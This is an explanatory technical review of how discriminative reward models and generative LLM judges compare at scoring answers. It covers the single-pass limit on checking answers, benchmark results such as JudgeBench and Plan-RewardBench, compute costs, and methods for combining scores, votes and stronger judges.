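Reward models learn from full answers, often several paragraphs long, so a single-token answer is very different from their training data. Some of the results look like noise from that mismatch. When the 2025 study asked for the greatest thing, person or concept, one reward model scored "Sports bra" highest of everything on the website's list. The preference for love or freedom is more systematic, since it appears across many prompts, several model sizes and two ways of measuring it. A search for high-scoring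 answers of several tokens gave similar results, though the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

Preference data may also contain few pairs that require a reward model to choose between love and freedom. Without such pairs, the ranking loss does not push the reward model away from the preference it inherited from the base model. The base model should matter less on questions that many pairs cover, such as whether to refuse a dangerous request. The one-word test therefore probably measures the base model's influence where it is strongest.

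A reward model's preference for one word also may not carry over to how it scores advice. An answer about whether to move abroad for a job could mention both family and independence, and its score would depend on much more than those two words. Neither study trained policies with the Gemma- and Llama-based reward models to see whether the policies gave different advice.

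## Answers whose correctness has to be worked out

A judge can recognize some wrong answers just by reading them, but for others it has to solve part of the problem first. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, found that this difference explains much of where cheap, fast judges do worse than expensive ones.

### Reading and deriving

Suppose a maths solution calculates 3 × 45 = 135 and then gives 153 as its final answer. A reader can spot the slip without knowing the question. One of the test problems in Li's study is different. A parachutist with a mass m of 80 kilograms falls from rest, with a drag constant k of 0.27, and the question is how far the parachutist falls before reaching 95 percent of terminal speed. The distance is

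h = −m log(1 − 0.95²) / (2k) = 345 metres

One answer chose 345 metres and the other 270. Neither number looks wrong, so a judge has to work out the formula to know which is right. A judge that writes no reasoning gave the answer with 270 a probability of 91 percent. GPT-6, which reasons before it answers, gave the one with 345 a probability of 94 percent. However, the derivation in the answer with 345 was faulty, so a judge that read both derivations closely could have had good reason to rate it lower.

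Programs show the same contrast. A function that should return the largest number in a list but calls `min` is visibly wrong. The error is harder to see in the following program, which searches a sorted list for the last entry no larger than a target. It keeps two bounds, `lo` and `hi`, and checks the entry halfway between them, `mid = (lo + hi) // 2`, where `//` rounds down. If that entry is no larger than the target, the program sets `lo = mid`, and otherwise it sets `hi = mid - 1`. This looks reasonable and narrows the range quickly, and one has to follow the loop to its last steps to find the bug. When the bounds reach 3 and 4, `mid` is 3, so if entry 3 is no larger than the target, `lo` stays at 3 and the loop never ends. The correct version adds 1 to `lo + hi` before halving.

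Whether an answer's correctness has to be worked out depends on the judge as well as on the problem. An experienced programmer can recognise a familiar bug at sight, and a reward model trained on many examples of that bug may do the same.

### The single-pass argument

There is a general argument for why discriminative reward models should do badly when a verdict has to be derived. It has three premises:

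1. The model computes its score in one pass over the text and writes no intermediate steps.
2. Some answers take more consecutive steps to check than one pass provides.
3. If the network can't carry out the check, training makes it rely on visible features that tend to accompany correct answers.

In a single pass, a reward model can carry out only a limited number of steps that each depend on the one before, because each layer works from the results of the layer below. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, has 32 layers. A longer answer lets the model compute more in parallel, but doesn't let it carry out more steps in sequence. A generative judge avoids this limit because each token it writes becomes part of its input, so the next pass through the layers can start from results it has already worked out.

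However, the answer often includes written steps. If a solution states that x = 12, then that 3x = 36, then that 3x + 5 = 41, the network can check each line against the one before it, all in parallel, instead of redoing the calculation in order. The limit should matter most when the answer leaves out the steps. Programs always do, because the text of a program doesn't show what happens when it runs. The limit should also matter when each line follows from the one before but the approach was wrong from the start.

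### JudgeBench and the value of written reasoning

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench*, a benchmark that helps to test whether real answers exceed what one pass can check. They started from difficult questions with known answers and sampled several answers to each from GPT-4o. They kept the questions that GPT-4o got right only some of the time, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question reliably will also struggle to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Because GPT-4o wrote both answers, the two are also similar in style.

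The 350 pairs cover 154 college-level exam questions, 98 reasoning problems such as logic puzzles, 56 maths problems (many from competitions) and 42 programming contest problems. Some answers had failed the automatic check only because of their formatting. To remove them, the team had a second model grade every answer and dropped those whose grade differed from the result of the automatic check.

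Generative judges compared each pair in both orders and got no credit for a pair if their verdict changed. A reward model scores each answer separately, so order can't affect its ranking. This gives reward models an advantage in the comparison. A reward model that assigned random scores would rank half the pairs correctly, but a judge that guessed independently each time would be right in both orders only a quarter of the time.

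| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B, discriminative | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 44.2 | 48.0 | 66.1 | 61.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o, solves the problem first | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 70.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 62.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 | 76.6 |
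| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

The best evidence that some checks need many steps comes from o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, because only its amount of reasoning varied between tests. Going from low to high effort raised its accuracy by 20 points on reasoning problems and 17 on coding, but by less than 5 on knowledge. This makes sense if recalling a fact takes few steps and solving a puzzle takes many. GPT-4o also improved when it wrote its own solution before judging, except on coding.

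The maths column fits the argument less well. The Skywork model writes nothing, yet it matched o3-mini at low effort on maths. It had the scoring advantage, however, and there were only 56 pairs. Another of the team's experiments, in which four language models both solved the problems and judged the answers, suggests why maths and coding differ. All four were more accurate as judges than as solvers on maths, but less accurate on coding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved 88 percent of the coding problems but judged only 64 percent of the coding pairs correctly. A judge can check the steps shown in a maths solution one at a time, but it has to work out the steps of a program itself.

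The five reward models in the 2024 study scored between 59 and 64 percent overall, and four of them scored exactly 50 percent on coding, the same as chance. The coding set had 42 pairs, so a model whose true accuracy is somewhat above chance could still score 50 percent.

### Skywork-Reward-V2 against GPT-6

Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University repeated the comparison with recent models. They tested the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Qwen3, one of the models trained on 26 million curated pairs. They also ran GPT-6 at its low reasoning setting and let it return only a verdict and probabilities.

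| Test | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 1,500 pairs | 94.0% | 92.5% |
| RewardBench 2, 100 prompts with four answers each | 79.0% | 75.0% |
| RM-Bench, both answers in the same style | 87.3% | 91.8% |
| RM-Bench, wrong answer more elaborately written | 70.6% | 90.1% |
| JudgeBench, 350 pairs | 71.1% | 93.1% |

Skywork is far smaller than GPT-6 and slightly more accurate on RewardBench, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would choose it. But on JudgeBench its error rate is four times as high as GPT-6's. Its lead on RewardBench may not mean much. The researchers had people re-examine disputed labels in a subset of 400 RewardBench pairs, and GPT-6 reached 95.2 percent with the corrected labels, but they didn't repeat this check for Skywork. Tan and colleagues also suspect that reward models score so well on RewardBench's maths and code because developers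 train them on the same sources.

To find out which skills cause the gap, Li's team sorted the test items by the kind of judgment they require. They did this for JEV, a commercial judging service, rather than for Skywork. JEV reads both answers together, follows written instructions, and returns a probability for each possible verdict without generating text.

| Kind of judgment | JEV | GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|
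| Refusing harmful requests | 96.5% | 94.5% |
| Chat quality | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Checking facts against supplied evidence | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Expert knowledge | 83.9% | 90.9% |
| Code | 78.8% | 91.7% |
| Maths | 81.8% | 96.2% |
| Logic puzzles | 68.4% | 95.9% |

On code, JEV did much worse when it had to work out what a program does than when it could find the bug by reading. RewardBench's code pairs contain bugs that are visible in the text, and JEV ranked all 297 pairs correctly, compared with 99.3 percent for GPT-6. On JudgeBench's contest problems, where a judge must trace what the program does, JEV scored 76.2 percent and GPT-6 scored 97.6 percent.

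Wrong labels don't explain the difference between JEV and GPT-6 on JudgeBench. The two disagreed on 69 pairs. People who examined these pairs without knowing the labels or which judge had given which verdict sided with GPT-6 on 57, with JEV on one, and reached no clear decision on 11. JEV fell behind on items that one to nine of thirteen other language models got wrong. Both judges were nearly perfect on items that all thirteen got right, and both scored 9.6 percent on items that at least ten got wrong, partly because many of those labels were doubtful.

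This breakdown is evidence about judging without written reasoning. It doesn't show that the ranking loss causes the same pattern, because JEV is not a discriminative reward model. Skywork's low score on JudgeBench fits the pattern, but without its per-skill scores we can't be sure it fails on the same questions.

### A check that fits into one pass

An answer can be easy to check even when it is hard to find. Razin and colleagues trained a discriminative reward model on one such problem, starting from a Pythia language model with 1 billion parameters. Each prompt described a graph with ten points and listed which were connected, and each answer listed the ten points in some order. The preferred answer was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route along the connections that visits every point once and returns to the start. In the rejected answer, at least one connection was missing. After training on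 1,000 pairs with the ranking loss, the model correctly ranked an average of 98.0 percent of the 200 test pairs over three runs.

Finding a Hamiltonian cycle in a large graph can take an enormous amount of search, since no known method is fast in all cases. Checking a proposed cycle is simple because the answer already contains the result of that search. The route has ten consecutive pairs of points, counting the return from the last to the first, and each pair must appear in the list of connections. The ten look-ups are independent, so a network can do them all in the same few layers and then combine the results.

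The test pairs may also have been easier than the task in general. The researchers built each graph from one cycle and added each remaining possible connection with a probability of 20 percent, which gives about 17 of the 45 possible connections. If the wrong routes were random orders, about six of the ten connections in an average one would be missing from the graph. The network could then get several look-ups wrong and still rank the pair correctly. Wrong routes with only one missing connection would have been a stricter test.

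The experiment still refutes the broad version of the single-pass argument, which holds that a model that can't solve a problem also can't judge its solutions. Implicit reward models trained on the same pairs reached 99.3 percent accuracy, but they never produced a valid cycle when asked to write answers. A reward model's ability to judge an answer in a single pass depends on whether the check divides into independent parts. In a logic puzzle or a loop, each step needs the result of the previous one, and the answer usually leaves those results out.

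### What takes the place of a check

According to the argument's last premise, a network that can't derive the verdict learns features that accompany it, such as length. On JudgeBench, the correct answer is the longer one in only 49.7 percent of pairs whose answers differ clearly in length, so Skywork's score of 71.1 percent shows that it has learned something beyond length. Style still affects it strongly, however. On RM-Bench, where every answer comes in several styles, Skywork's accuracy was 17 points lower when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one than when both answers had the same style. GPT-6's accuracy was less than 2 points lower. The two models are only 4.5 points apart when the styles match, so most of the difference between them on those hard pairs comes from style.

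It is less clear that models rely on style *because* they can't derive the answer. If they did, elaborate wrong answers should mislead them most in maths and code, where answers are hardest to check. But for JEV, the only judge without written reasoning whose results Li's team broke down by subject, accuracy fell most in chat. It went from 87.7 percent on pairs in the same style to 68.2 percent on the hard pairs, compared with a fall from 80.1 to 73.2 in maths and from 72.6 to 67.6 in code. The styles differ most in length in the chat section, which probably explains part of the larger drop there.

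Judging whether a solution is internally consistent is a more useful substitute for checking whether it is correct. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* examined this by changing the reward model's input. Its experiments with Llama models are the most informative. A 1-billion-parameter Llama policy wrote eight solutions to each problem, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model picked one. The figures below are averages over four maths tests.

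| What the reward model read | Accuracy of the chosen solution |
|---|---|
| Nothing, one solution without selection | 24.8% |
| The question and the full solution | 35.2% |
| The full solution without the question | 32.2% |
| The question and the second half of the solution | 32.2% |
| The question and the first half of the solution | 32.6% |
| The full solution under the wrong question | 24.0% |

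The reward model does use the question. Selecting solutions with it gains 10.4 points when it is given the right question, 3 points less without the question, and nothing with the wrong question. Three-quarters of the gain remains when the model is given only the first half of each solution, which leaves out the final answer. A solution that starts well usually ends well, so the model can pick good solutions without checking any final answers.

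*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* also measured how much the scores themselves changed, using a smaller reward model. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed the scores a lot, especially on grade-school problems. The paper treats this as evidence for its conclusion about consistency, but a perfect checker's scores would also change, because the old solution is wrong for the new numbers. Removing everything except the final answer from a solution is a better test, because a model that worked out the problem itself could score the answer alone. This also changed the scores a lot, most of all on the harder problems. That result fits the single-pass argument, although the scores could also have changed because the model doesn't usually see bare answers.

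The study focused on reward models that estimate the probability that a solution is correct, and it describes training them on single solutions marked right or wrong. Judging by consistency is therefore not unique to models trained with the ranking loss.

### Judging what an agent did

Longer records of work should be very hard to judge in a single pass. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of agent trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of a conversation in which a language model calls tools, such as a search service, and reads their results. The pairs test whether the agent plans well, recovers from errors and refuses harmful requests, and what it does when the available tools are irrelevant or missing.

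The generative judges read both trajectories together and wrote a critique with their choice, while the discriminative models scored each trajectory separately. Four of the seven test sets cover planning, so planning has a weight of four-sevenths in the overall figure.

| Model | Planning | Error recovery | Refusals | Irrelevant or missing tools | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B, discriminative | 72.3 | 69.8 | 58.5 | 66.9 | 69.2 |
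| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B, discriminative | 66.9 | 75.4 | 56.9 | 65.5 | 66.5 |
| QRM-Gemma-2, 27B, discriminative | 52.1 | 49.3 | 54.9 | 56.9 | 52.8 |
| Qwen-Plus | 74.1 | 73.8 | 55.9 | 63.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3 235B, instruction-tuned | 73.1 | 68.8 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking version | 66.9 | 66.5 | 78.9 | 67.4 | 68.6 |
| GPT-5 | 64.0 | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.7 | 68.5 |

The best judge, Qwen-Plus, is less than one point ahead of INF-ORM, the 70-billion-parameter discriminative model. On planning, INF-ORM scored 8 points higher than GPT-5, and the thinking version of Qwen3, which reasons at greater length, scored 6 points lower than the ordinary version. These results don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that discriminative models lack the depth of reasoning that planning requires.

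Discriminative models are well suited to judging error recovery because a failed tool call leaves an error message in the record. The model can detect the error and whether the agent then changed its approach. Skywork scored 75.4 percent, slightly above the best generative judge at 74.9 percent.

On refusals, all six discriminative models scored between 49 and 59 percent. With only 51 such pairs, each figure could be off by about 14 points, but GPT-5's 84.8 is clearly better. The difficulty here seems to be knowing the benchmark's rules rather than deriving a result. One unsafe step late in a conversation makes the whole trajectory bad, however helpful the rest was, and an agent should refuse for safety reasons, not because it lacks a tool. A developer can include such rules in a generative judge's instructions. A discriminative model has only what it learned in training, where long helpful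 conversations probably won most of the time. Discriminative models do well on ordinary safety questions, such as those in RewardBench 2. Generative judges' refusal scores ranged from 41 to 85 percent, so writing a critique doesn't ensure good performance on these pairs.

Above 32,000 tokens, several judges fell below chance. Accuracy declined most steeply among judges that read both trajectories together, and more gradually among the discriminative models, which read one trajectory at a time.

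The labels should be treated with some caution. Three language models scored the trajectories using detailed rubrics, and another round of model judgments confirmed the pairs, so the high scores of some judges could partly reflect preferences they share with the models that made the labels. Two people independently judged 291 of the pairs, and their agreement with each other (Cohen's kappa) was between 0.71 and 0.86, which is good for this kind of task.

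### Loss, single pass, size and data

Skywork and GPT-6 differ in training loss, reasoning, size and data, so the 22-point gap between them on JudgeBench can't be attributed to any one of these. Comparisons that change fewer of them at once give a better idea of what each contributes.

The ranking loss is probably not the main cause. In Li's tests on JudgeBench, GPT-4.1 answering without reasoning scored 71.7 percent, about the same as Skywork, and Qwen3 32B with its reasoning switched off scored 66.9 percent, though neither model judges through a score head trained on pairs. The loss may still make the problem worse because it produces weak gradients for similar answers, which Xie and colleagues corrected. None of these studies isolated the effect of the loss by training the same network on the same data with different losses and comparing the results on JudgeBench.

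Models built on Qwen3.8 27B show the effect of the single pass most clearly. The unmodified model scored 69.7 percent on JudgeBench when Li's team read verdicts directly from its label probabilities, and 74.3 percent with a low level of reasoning. Nine models that other developers had tuned from it to give verdicts without writing any text all scored at least 75 percent. Training for the task therefore improved scores about as much as a little reasoning did. More reasoning would presumably have helped further, as it did for o3-mini.

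There may still be a limit to how accurate models that write nothing can be. The best of the 21 open models of this kind that the team tested scored 82.6 percent, more than 10 points below GPT-6. On a second set of JudgeBench pairs, with answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, JEV scored 70.9 percent and GPT-6 scored 94.7. But GPT-6 may also know more mathematics and programming than these models, so measuring the effect of its reasoning would require testing it with the reasoning switched off.

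Larger reward models tend to do better, but not consistently. Among the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which share their training data, the 8-billion-parameter version beat the smallest on JudgeBench by 6 points when built on Qwen3 and by 15 when built on Llama. Yet in Plan-RewardBench, the 27-billion-parameter model scored lowest of the discriminative models, below one with 7 billion. Tan and colleagues found only small differences between reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters and concluded that data quality matters more than size. Their comparison can't show this because, as they acknowledge, the models had probably learned from similar data.

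The Skywork models provide better evidence on the effect of training data. In 2024, the version built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3 percent on JudgeBench. Its successor, built on the same model and still limited to one pass, scored 80.0 percent after training on the curated pairs. This is the largest improvement in any of these comparisons. Li's test used the weaker version built on Qwen3, so it understates how well the best discriminative models perform. On RM-Bench, GPT-6 averaged 90.7 percent on Li's sample of 500 prompts, about two points below the newer Llama version's result in its developers' own test, though the two samples differ.

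Better data could have raised these scores by training the network to carry out more of the checks within its layers, or to recognize subtler signs of a correct answer, such as how well the steps of a solution fit together. Both would produce the same accuracy on JudgeBench, but they would produce different scores for a polished solution that misreads the problem in its first step and reasons correctly from there.

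## The cost of scoring, and sharing the work with judges that write out reasons

A judge that writes out its reasoning is better at checking answers whose correctness has to be worked out, but it takes far longer on each one. Training a policy can require hundreds of thousands of judgments, so developers often choose a kind of reward model based on how much compute it needs. Several teams have looked for ways to use written reasoning only where it helps.

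### Why one pass is cheap

A language model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, for every token it processes. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs roughly 1.6 × 10¹³ operations for a text of 1,000 tokens, whether it is reading the text or writing it.

Reading is still much faster than writing. The model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once, layer by layer, but it has to write tokens one at a time because each depends on the ones before it. For each new token, the processor must also fetch all the weights from memory again (16 gigabytes for this model in the usual 16-bit format), and it does little arithmetic with them before the next fetch. Requests handled together can share each fetch, but the processor still has to fetch the weights at every step.

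A discriminative reward model only has to process the text it scores, but a generative judge may also write thousands of tokens before its verdict. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, timed both approaches on one model with 8 billion parameters. The model took 0.12 seconds to name the better of two answers with its first token and 27 seconds when it reasoned first, about 230 times as long.

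### Scoring each answer or comparing them

The number of calls matters too. A discriminative reward model scores m answers in m passes, and sorting the scores then ranks the answers at no real cost. A judge that compares two answers at a time may need many more calls:

| Method | Calls for m answers | m = 8 | m = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each answer separately | m | 8 | 32 |
| Find only the best, comparing each answer with the best so far | m − 1 | 7 | 31 |
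| Compare every pair once | m(m − 1)/2 | 28 | 496 |
| Compare every pair in both orders | m(m − 1) | 56 | 992 |
| Compare each answer with 8 fixed reference answers | 8m | 64 | 256 |

A sorting procedure could rank m answers with roughly m log₂ m comparisons, but it relies on the judge's verdicts never contradicting each other. Each comparison also covers two answers instead of one. Because a judge's written verdicts can vary between runs, developers may repeat each comparison. Eight answers form 28 pairs, so eight votes on each pair take 224 calls. A discriminative reward model needs only eight passes, one per answer, because its scores are repeatable.

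### A small scorer for maths solutions

In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this difference matters when a policy writes many solutions to a maths problem and has to submit one. Their scorer is a 1.5-billion-parameter discriminative reward model. For training, they took solutions to each problem from ten language models and had a program mark them right or wrong. They dropped problems that all ten models solved or all ten failed, which left 11,420 groups of solutions.

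The loss is the ranking loss, averaged over every pair of a correct and an incorrect solution in a group, plus a small term that keeps the scores near zero:

loss = −average of log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + 0.005 × average of r²

Scoring a group of four correct and six incorrect solutions takes ten passes and gives 24 pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. The scorer's input is the final write-up of each solution, without the long reasoning that the policy produced beforehand. Including that reasoning made the scorer less accurate.

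The test problems came from AIME, an American competition for secondary school students, and the policy had 32 billion parameters. The written judge was Heimdall, a model of the same size that reasons about a solution before giving its verdict. These are the average costs for one problem from the 2025 competition:

| Step | Arithmetic operations | Time on one H100 processor |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 32 solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 seconds |
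| Scoring all 32 | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 seconds |
| One written check of each | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | about 1,710 seconds |

The last time figure is half the time the team measured for checking each solution twice. Scoring adds 2 percent to the computation needed to write the solutions, while one round of written checks takes more computation than writing them.

The written checks need 76 times as many operations as the scores, but much of this gap comes from model size. Heimdall has about 21 times as many parameters as the scorer, and arithmetic per token grows roughly in proportion. The additional tokens account for the remaining factor of about 3.6. By the same estimate, a scorer with 32 billion parameters would need almost 9 × 10¹⁵ operations, adding over 40 percent to the operations needed for the solutions, compared with 2 percent for the smaller scorer.

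One round of written checks takes about 1,000 times as long as scoring. Dividing by 21 to adjust for model size leaves a factor of about 50. That is much more than the factor of 3.6 for arithmetic, because Heimdall has to produce its tokens one after another. The 50 is a rough figure, since running time doesn't grow exactly with model size. The experiment also doesn't show whether a written judge with 1.5 billion parameters would be accurate enough to be useful.

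### Combining the score with a vote

The low-compute score was a poor way to choose a solution on its own. A simpler method, which needs no reward model, is to submit the most common final answer among the solutions. Montgomery and colleagues compared the two methods and tried two ways of combining them. GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in science, a subject the scorer was not trained on.

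| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 51.9% | 67.0% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Highest score of 32 | 60.8% | 79.1% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Most common answer of 32 | 66.6% | 83.4% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Highest total score | 68.8% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Highest average score, with a penalty for rare answers | 69.1% | 85.5% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

Best-of-32 fails whenever the scorer ranks a single wrong solution first, and each additional candidate is another chance for that to happen. A vote is safer because correct solutions all reach the same answer while wrong ones tend to reach different answers, but it fails when many solutions make the same mistake.

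The most accurate combination on AIME 2025 groups the solutions by final answer. If nₐ of the N solutions give answer a, its value is

average score of those solutions − α × ln N / (nₐ + 1)

and the answer with the highest value wins. The team set α to 0.5. With α at zero only the average score would count, and with a very large α the rule would become an ordinary vote.

Suppose 20 of 32 solutions answer 204 with an average score of 0.5, 11 answer 210 with an average of 0.7, and one answers 96 with a score of 0.95, the highest of any solution. Best-of-32 picks 96 and the vote picks 204. The penalties are 0.08 for 204, 0.14 for 210 and 0.87 for 96. Subtracting them from the average scores leaves 0.42, 0.56 and 0.08, so the rule picks 210, which has both reasonable support and good scores.

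This rule also works when reward model scores have no fixed zero point. Adding a constant to every score for a problem raises every average equally, so the winner stays the same. Such a shift can change the winner under the rule based on total scores. In the example, that rule picks 204, with a total of 10 against 7.7 for 210. Subtracting 0.4 from every score changes the totals to 2 and 3.3, and 210 wins. The training term that keeps scores near zero should make such shifts smaller.

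On AIME 2025 the combination beat the vote by 2.5 points, which is less than one of the competition's 30 problems. The gains on the other three tests were between 0.8 and 2.1 points, so the benefit is probably real but modest. The combination adds almost no compute if the developer already generates 32 solutions. But it only works when a program can check whether two solutions have the same answer, which rules out letters, essays and most chatbot requests.

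### The budget above which written checking wins

Time spent on checking could instead go into writing more solutions. The combined method was more accurate than Heimdall at any budget below 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per problem, or about 22.5 minutes on one processor, and Heimdall was more accurate above that. This comparison uses two written checks per solution, Heimdall's most efficient setting. By the figures in the table, this budget allows about 34 solutions with scores, or eight or nine with two written checks each. The first few dozen solutions add a lot, because a judge can pick a correct answer only if the policy has written one. Later solutions mostly repeat earlier answers, so better judgment then helps more than additional solutions.

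The paper's largest reported advantage, 15.3 points at 13.8 minutes, is less impressive than it sounds because Heimdall had only one solution to choose from. According to the team's timings, 13.8 minutes is just enough to write one solution and check it twice. At 15.7 minutes, which allowed four solutions to be written and checked, the advantage fell to 2.8 points. The exact threshold would change with a different policy, a smaller written judge or easier problems.

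### The same data for both kinds

Heimdall and the small scorer differ in size and training as well as in whether they write out reasons. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of reward model more directly by training both from the same Llama models on the same 400,000 preference pairs. Its generative model reads both answers together and outputs only "A" or "B", so the comparison doesn't test the effect of written reasoning. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs from the training source and on two benchmarks with other kinds of data.

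| Reward model | Held-out pairs | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative, 8B | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Generative, 8B | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| GRAM, 8B | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |
| Discriminative, 3B | 68.3% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
| Generative, 3B | 65.3% | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| GRAM, 3B | 70.6% | 83.6% | 81.9% |

At both sizes, the discriminative models did better on familiar data and the plain generative ones did better on shifted data. GRAM, an improved generative model, first learns to write both answers of a pair from the prompt, without preference labels. It then learns to choose between them using label smoothing, which treats each label as only 90 percent certain.

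Wang and colleagues suggest that the ranking loss is such a strong training signal that a discriminative model overfits, while the longer and more varied input of a generative model makes the task harder and forces it to learn more general patterns. But their own derivation casts doubt on the part about the loss. Let Δ be the network's output for the correct label minus its output for the wrong one. With smoothing of strength ε, the loss for choosing between the two labels is

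−log σ(Δ) + εΔ

Without smoothing (ε = 0), this is exactly the ranking loss, with Δ as the margin. With ε at 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of log 9, or about 2.2, so training no longer pushes the margin beyond that point. The plain generative model had no smoothing and still did better on shifted data, so its advantage must come from something other than the form of the loss, such as reading both answers side by side or keeping the vocabulary layer from pretraining. Adding a text-writing loss to the 8B discriminative model raised its RewardBench score to 77.4 percent, closing more than half of the gap to the generative model, which suggests that preserving pretrained abilities matters. At 3B, though, the same addition lowered the score to 71.2 percent.

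Better data can matter more than whether a reward model is generative or discriminative. With more fine-tuning data, the generative model GRAM reached 91.6 percent on RewardBench, below the 96.4 percent of Skywork-Reward-V2, a discriminative model built on Llama 3.1 8B.

### Why a good ranking can make a poor reward

In *RRC*, the generative model lost most of its ranking advantage when the probability of its verdict served as the reward. Both kinds of reward model learned from the same 40,500 labelled pairs, but only the generative one also learned from the annotators' written explanations.

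The probability comes from comparing a sampled answer with a reference answer from the policy. Once the judge has written several paragraphs arguing for the sampled answer, its verdict is almost certain. In a related test with a judge that rated single answers, 42 percent of the probabilities were below 0.1, 46 percent were above 0.9, and 12 percent were in between. If five of eight answers clearly beat the reference, all five get a reward of about 1, and the policy learns nothing about which of them is best. The probability also measures the judge's confidence rather than how much better the answer is.

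*RRC* addresses this by keeping the judge's verdicts and ignoring its probabilities. In one version, the judge compares every pair among the policy's eight answers, and each answer's reward is 0.1 times its number of wins. This is the Borda count again, applied to answers to a single prompt. When the verdicts form a cycle, the method searches for the order that contradicts the fewest of them. In the other version, the judge compares each answer with eight fixed answers, called anchors, from a reference model. The table shows results for 8B reward models and a Llama 3.1 8B policy that reasons before answering. In AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench, a language model judges answers to open-ended requests. MATH-500 consists of competition math problems.

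| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 | – |
| Discriminative score | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 | 8.2 hours |
| Probability of the generative verdict | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 | 10.5 hours |
| Wins against the other answers | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 | 13.2 hours |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 | 10.6 hours |
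| Wins against anchors, eight votes per comparison | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 | 11.8 hours |

With probabilities as rewards, the generative model did better than the discriminative one on AlpacaEval 2 and slightly worse on the other two tests. With win counts as rewards, it did clearly better on all three. More computation alone doesn't explain the gain. With 3B reward models, averaging the probabilities from an equal number of calls gave 30.1 on AlpacaEval 2, while counting wins among the policy's answers gave 36.4. The language models that judged the open-ended tests may share some preferences with a generative reward model, but scores also rose on MATH-500, which has fixed answers.

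Counting wins can hide how much better one answer is than another. If the judge is consistent, eight answers always get 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins against each other, whether the best one is far ahead or barely ahead. *RRC* argues that a bigger difference in quality produces a bigger difference in wins, but that isn't true of these counts. Wins against anchors can show some of the difference, since two equally good answers will usually beat the same anchors.

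The training times are also hard to interpret. Anchors, which the paper presents as a way to save calls, do so only when there are fewer than (m − 1)/2 of them for m answers, or at most three for eight answers. With eight anchors, the judge makes 64 comparisons per prompt instead of 28, yet the run was shorter. The reported hours must therefore depend on how the team scheduled the work as well as on the number of calls. The discriminative model was still the fastest, but by much less than the compute needed for a single judgment would suggest, because training a policy takes time whatever the source of the reward.

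### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A developer can also let a small reward model decide the clear cases and send the rest to a reasoning model. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, did this with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Their reward model reads two answers together and returns the margin between them in one pass, instead of scoring each answer separately.

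They chose this design because uncertainty is hard to define for separate scores. Those scores have no fixed zero point, so a wide spread across models may not indicate uncertainty. The spread of the margins would avoid this problem, but measuring it requires training and running several models, and the team wanted an estimate from a single pass.

A margin near zero can mean that people would be divided over the two answers, in which case a stronger judge has little to add. The pair may also be unlike anything in the training data, and here a stronger judge could help. Xu and colleagues therefore ignore the margin when deciding which pairs to send on and use

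u = √(1 + 10v)

where v measures how far the pair's hidden state is from those of the training pairs. For familiar pairs u is close to 1. The model had learned from only 6,766 pairs, so much of the test data was unfamiliar. The table shows accuracy as more pairs go to DeepSeek-R1, with the same number of randomly chosen pairs for comparison.

| Pairs sent on (RewardBench, RM-Bench) | RewardBench, most uncertain | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, most uncertain | RM-Bench, random |
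|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 9.2%, 10.7% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 24.1%, 26.7% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 42.5%, 44.1% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

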